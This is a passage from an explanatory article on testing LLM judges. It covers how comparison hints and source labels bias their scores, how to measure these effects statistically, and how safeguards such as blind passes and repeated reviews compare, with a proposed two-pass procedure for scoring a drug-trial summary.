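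Counting every objection as a catch would also reward judges that object to everything. In the amendment-record test by Shah and colleagues, Gemini raised some objection to 22 of 48 answers that correctly cited the newer document, but never wrongly called that document outdated. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) adds a useful rule that each finding can match only one planted error and each error earns credit only once per review, so a vague remark about "several inaccuracies" can't count as two catches.

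The test should include some summaries without defects, because a judge can catch more defects just by reporting more of them. In Xue's study, the model that most often named both planted defects also reported defects in 98 of 100 records that had none. Its list of findings was exactly right for only 21 of the 100 records with two defects.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
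| Listed catches | Share of summaries in which the judge names the listed defect |
| Unlisted catches | Share in which it names the unlisted defect |
| False alarms | Reported defects that the summary doesn't have, including repaired ones |
| Mean score shift | Average difference between the hinted and unhinted scores of the same summary |
| Variance within hints | Variance of repeated scores with the same hint |
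| Variance between hints | Variance of the average scores for different hints, after a correction for noise |
| Agreement with people | Average distance from expert scores, and how well the rankings match |

The correction is needed because averages from a few calls differ by chance even if the hints have no effect. Suppose the judge scores a summary four times with each of three hints. The three average scores have a variance of 1.1, and scores from repeated calls with the same hint have a variance of 0.4. Chance alone gives an average of four scores a variance of 0.4/4 = 0.1, which leaves 1.0 for the hints. Three hints are too few for a reliable estimate from one summary, so this figure should be averaged over many summaries.

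The margin of error should come from resampling summaries, not calls, because a hundred more calls about one summary don't show how hints affect the scores of others. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* used only 20 texts, so it resampled those texts rather than the many repeated scores. For 200 summaries, a program would draw 200 at random with replacement, keep all the calls about each one together, and recalculate the result. The middle 95% of the results from 1,000 such draws gives the margin of error.

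### An example with 200 summaries

Suppose a team runs this test on 200 summaries, with these invented results:

| | No hint | True hint |
|---|---|---|
| Listed defects caught | 140 (70%) | 190 (95%) |
| Unlisted defects caught | 120 (60%) | 80 (40%) |
| All defects caught | 260 of 400 (65%) | 270 of 400 (67.5%) |

With the hint, the judge catches a third fewer unlisted defects, even though the overall rate rises by 2.5 points. A team that looked only at the overall rate would miss this loss and conclude that the hint helps a little. The extra catches are also less useful than they seem, because the team already knew about the listed defects when it wrote the hints.

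To test whether the loss could be due to chance, we can compare the judge's results on each summary with and without the hint. Of the 120 unlisted defects the judge caught without the hint, it missed 50 with it. It also caught 10 that it had missed without the hint. If each loss counts as −1, each gain as +1 and each unchanged result as 0, the average change is (10 − 50)/200 = −0.20, a drop of 20 percentage points.

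The average of the squared values is 60/200, or 0.30, so the variance is 0.30 − 0.20² = 0.26. The standard error is √(0.26/200) = 0.036, or 3.6 points, and the 95% confidence interval is a loss of about 13 to 27 points. If the hint had no effect, gains and losses would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 10 would occur less than once in a million tests.

If the team had made five calls per summary and treated all 1,000 results as independent, the standard error would have appeared to be √(0.26/1000), or 1.6 points. But if the five calls about each summary always gave the same result, the four extra calls would add no information, and the true standard error would still be 3.6 points.

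Small tests can miss even serious losses. In a test with 24 cases, like Shah and colleagues', at least six results have to change, all in the same direction, for the outcome to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level (2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.031). If the share of changed results stayed at 30%, a team would need about 930 summaries to have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller loss of five points.

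A judge could report 95% of the listed defects just by copying the hint, so the repaired summaries show how far to trust that figure. Suppose the judge reports a wrong dose in 30 of 200 repaired summaries with the old hint and in 2 without it. Then it sometimes repeats the hint without checking, and it probably copied some of the 190 defects it reported correctly too.

### Testing judges with labels that should not matter

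Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, ran a similar set of contrasts with labels in place of hints. Five small open-weight judges compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. The main pairs were two versions of the same content by one language model. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. A label on each summary named its supposed source, either a language model or a traditional program, and the test had five conditions:

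- **Blind:** no labels.
- **True:** summary 1 has the language-model label and summary 2 the traditional one. Since one model wrote both summaries in the main pairs, the label on summary 2 is wrong there too.
- **Flipped:** the labels are swapped.
- **Placebo:** the labels look credible but carry no information.
- **Revealed afterwards:** the judge decides with flipped labels, then sees the true ones and can change its verdict.

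The researchers compared three ways of judging two summaries. The judge gave a verdict directly, assessed four criteria first, or followed a protocol called Proof-Before-Preference. In this protocol, the judge writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting a passage for each, and can't edit the notes afterwards. It then scores both summaries using only the notes, and the scores determine the verdict.

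These are the ranges across the five judges:

| | Direct verdict | Criteria first | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called a tie, blind | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Chose summary 1, blind | 46–55% | 10–21% | 3–9% |
| Chose summary 1, true labels | 75–100% | 66–92% | 4–9% |
| Chose summary 1, flipped labels | 75–100% | 65–90% | 4–9% |
| Chose summary 1, placebo labels | 23–100% | 13–88% | 4–10% |
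| Changed verdict after the reveal | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |

Proof-Before-Preference was by far the steadiest. Criteria without fixed notes offered little protection and did worse than a direct verdict when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text.

It's less clear what swayed the other judges. A judge that prefers the language-model label should have switched to summary 2 when the labels were swapped, but most verdicts still favoured summary 1. The study also reports no control in which the judge answers again without new information, so some of the changes after the reveal may come from asking twice.

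Proof-Before-Preference has weak points too. Tapwal and colleagues calculated what share of the shift in verdicts went toward the summary favoured by the labels. Even with the protocol, this share was as high as 0.77 with true labels, and 0.50 to 0.63 for some judges with placebo labels. Hardly any verdicts moved, however, so even a high share reflects a small change. Qwen2.5 7B, the judge with the 0.77 share, chose the favoured summary 68 times in 1,000 instead of 58.

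The many ties are a bigger limitation. They were correct for these pairs, but a judge that calls nearly everything a tie will also appear unaffected by labels. The results don't show whether a judge using the protocol still picks the better summary when only one has a wrong dose. A team adapting the protocol for hints should therefore check that good and bad outputs still get different scores.

Explanations changed a lot even when the verdict stayed the same, and the average distance between them was 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. A hint could likewise change the defects a judge lists to justify a score without changing the score.

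The labels also stayed visible while the judge wrote its notes, so they could have influenced what it quoted. A hint would be safer if the judge saw it only after finishing its notes. The study reports no margins of error or measured costs.

### When the evidence gives the score away

Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, tried hiding the earlier score from the judge. They studied a system that screens Bitcoin transactions for illicit activity. A detector gives each transaction a risk score, one language model gathers evidence, and another, the judge, decides whether to flag the transaction. The judge normally sees the risk score. The blind-first version hides it, and a person reviews any case in which the judge disagrees with a separate automatic rule.

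This is how often each judge flagged a transaction:

| Judge | Risk score | Legal, high score | Legal, low score | Illicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Visible | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hidden | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Visible | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Hidden | 72% | 37% | 75% |

Llama had mostly been following the score when it could see it, and it flagged every case once the score was hidden. Blinding therefore exposed Llama's inability to tell the cases apart by itself but couldn't fix it.

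Qwen did better, but it still flagged legal transactions more often when their hidden score was high. The model that gathered the evidence had seen the score and had investigated high-scoring transactions differently. A simple classifier could often tell high-scoring cases from low-scoring ones using features such as the number of lookups. It reached 0.80, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.49 when the researchers shuffled the labels. They conclude that hiding a score from a judge does not fully blind it if the evidence still reflects that score.

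The same thing could happen with the drug summary. Suppose a program sees the critique about the dose before it picks excerpts from a long trial report for the judge. It may pick the methods section and leave out the section on side effects. Even a judge that never sees the hint would then miss the side effect. For a blind pass, the judge should get the whole report, or excerpts chosen without the hint.

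Blinding also made more work for people. The share of legal transactions sent to a person rose from 57% to 73% with Qwen and from 50% to 100% with Llama. But all eight illicit transactions also reached a person with either judge. Before blinding, they did so in 45% of Qwen's repeated runs and 35% of Llama's. Eight cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, and both models are small and old.

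### Searching again for what the hint leaves out

Another option is to ask the judge to look again for defects that aren't on the list. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *CR-Bench-v2*, using 174 code changes that each had one known bug. Four models reviewed the code either once or with further rounds of criticising and revising their own review. The extra rounds raised the share of known bugs found by 2.9 to 12.6 percentage points, depending on the model and on which of three judges graded the reviews. The gain was statistically significant in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and judge. The share of useful comments also rose. Even with these gains, the best models found only about a third of the bugs.

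Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, got a much less encouraging result. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts with five planted errors each. These are the averages per piece:

| Review | Planted errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 53% | 5.2 |
| Another pass that sees the questions from the first | 59% | 9.2 |
| Another pass that sees the questions and the author's answers | 61% | 8.5 |
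| Another pass from scratch | 62% | 9.7 |

The extra pass always found more errors, but it also raised many false alarms for each one. When the reviewer saw questions and answers, it raised about nine new false alarms for every additional error it found. Song attributes this to pressure to report something when few errors are left to find. In a pilot, the reviewer also started criticising the author's answers instead of the document, which is a reason to keep earlier discussions out of the prompt for a new search.

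The studies' results may differ because Pereira and colleagues' models could revise their comments and remove weak ones. Pereira and colleagues also gave credit for any useful comment, whereas Song counted everything except the planted errors as a false alarm, including any real errors that nobody had planted. A new search for defects is therefore worth trying if someone checks its findings, but risky if each finding automatically lowers the score.

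Repeating the same search has limited value. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), a single review found 50.4% of planted defects, and three independent reviews together found 54.4%. The study didn't test more specific requests, such as comparing every side effect in the report with the summary, but these might find more because they direct the judge to something it tends to skip.

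### Comparing the safeguards

No study has tested any of these safeguards with comparison critiques as hints. Some have support from related tasks, but using several rivals to write hints for scoring is only a proposal.

| Safeguard | What it helps with | What it doesn't fix | Extra cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind pass before the hint | Keeps a score and a list of defects that the hint can't affect | Defects the judge misses without a hint | One call | Tested with hidden risk scores, with mixed results |
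| Separate search for unlisted defects | Finds some defects that the judge missed | Adds false alarms | One call, plus checking | Tested in code and document review, with mixed results |
| Removing scores and verdicts | Prevents a pull toward an old number or label | The influence of the listed defects | Almost none | Scores and labels distort judgments, but nobody has tested their removal from a critique |
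| Hints from different rivals | Makes the list longer and less dependent on one rival | Defects that all the rivals share | At least two comparisons per rival, plus checking | Proposal |
| No hint, more averaging | Reduces noise without any risk of anchoring | Defects the judge misses every time | Several calls, but none to make a hint | Tested, with clear gains for some judges |

Removing scores and verdicts from the hint is the easiest safeguard to choose because it takes almost no work and loses no specific evidence. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* calls leaving out such data the direct safeguard when the workflow allows it. Warnings to ignore old scores and notes that a list is incomplete help some judges but not others, so they can't replace the other safeguards.

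Averaging scores suits a judge that is noisy but usually finds the defects. If the judge keeps missing a defect that comparisons reveal, it is more promising to have it score the response without the hint first and then check the hint. Using comparisons with several rival responses is mainly worthwhile when those comparisons already exist, for example because a team has compared several models on the same task.

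### Two passes for the drug-trial summary

The following procedure combines a blind pass with a limited use of the hint. The procedure as a whole is a proposal.

1. **Blind pass.** In a fresh call, give the judge the task, the whole trial report, the summary and the criteria. Ask for a list of defects with the relevant passages from both texts. For an omission, the passage from the report is enough. Don't mention the comparison.
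2. **Save the list.** The judge can't change or delete entries later.
3. **Hint check.** In another fresh call, give the judge the report, the summary and the hint. Ask only whether the summary has the listed defect, and require a quotation from each text. Don't include the list from the blind pass.
4. **Check the findings.** Compare every quoted passage with the original texts and discard defects that the texts don't support.
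5. **Combine the lists and calculate the score.** Use deductions that the team set before it saw any results.

When the two passes are combined, either can add a confirmed defect, and that defect stays even if the other pass doesn't mention it. A defect that appears in both lists counts once. If the hint is wrong, for instance because someone has corrected the dose, the result of the blind pass stands. If the passes contradict each other about a passage and the check can't settle it, a person decides.

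Suppose the team deducts points as the expert did earlier, five for the wrong dose and one for each other defect. The blind pass finds only the overstated benefit, so the summary would score 9 out of 10. The hint check confirms the wrong dose and lowers the score to 4. An expert would give 3, deducting another point for the missing side effect, which neither pass found. An additional search could check the summary for each side effect listed in the report. If it finds the omission, the score becomes 3.

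Fixed deductions don't suit every task. For a creative text, another call might have to score the output using the combined list. That list would then be a hint too, so the team would need to test the final call in the same way.

On the 200 invented summaries, the procedure would keep the 120 unlisted defects found in the blind pass. If the hint check also confirms the 190 listed defects that the hinted judge found, the procedure would find 310 of the 400 defects, or 77.5%, compared with 67.5% for the hinted judge alone. This assumes that the check in step 4 never discards a real defect.

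If the hint check also asked for a full new evaluation, it would add the 10 unlisted defects that only the hinted judge caught, raising the unlisted total to 130. But another blind pass might have found just as many, because results vary between calls. A fair test would therefore compare the procedure with two blind passes, and also with one blind pass plus as many extra calls as it takes to produce the hint.

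False alarms also add up. If each of two full evaluations wrongly reports a defect in 10% of summaries, and these errors are independent, 19% of summaries (1 − 0.9²) will have at least one false alarm before the check in step 4. Limiting the hint check to a single question should lower that percentage, and it leaves fewer findings to check.
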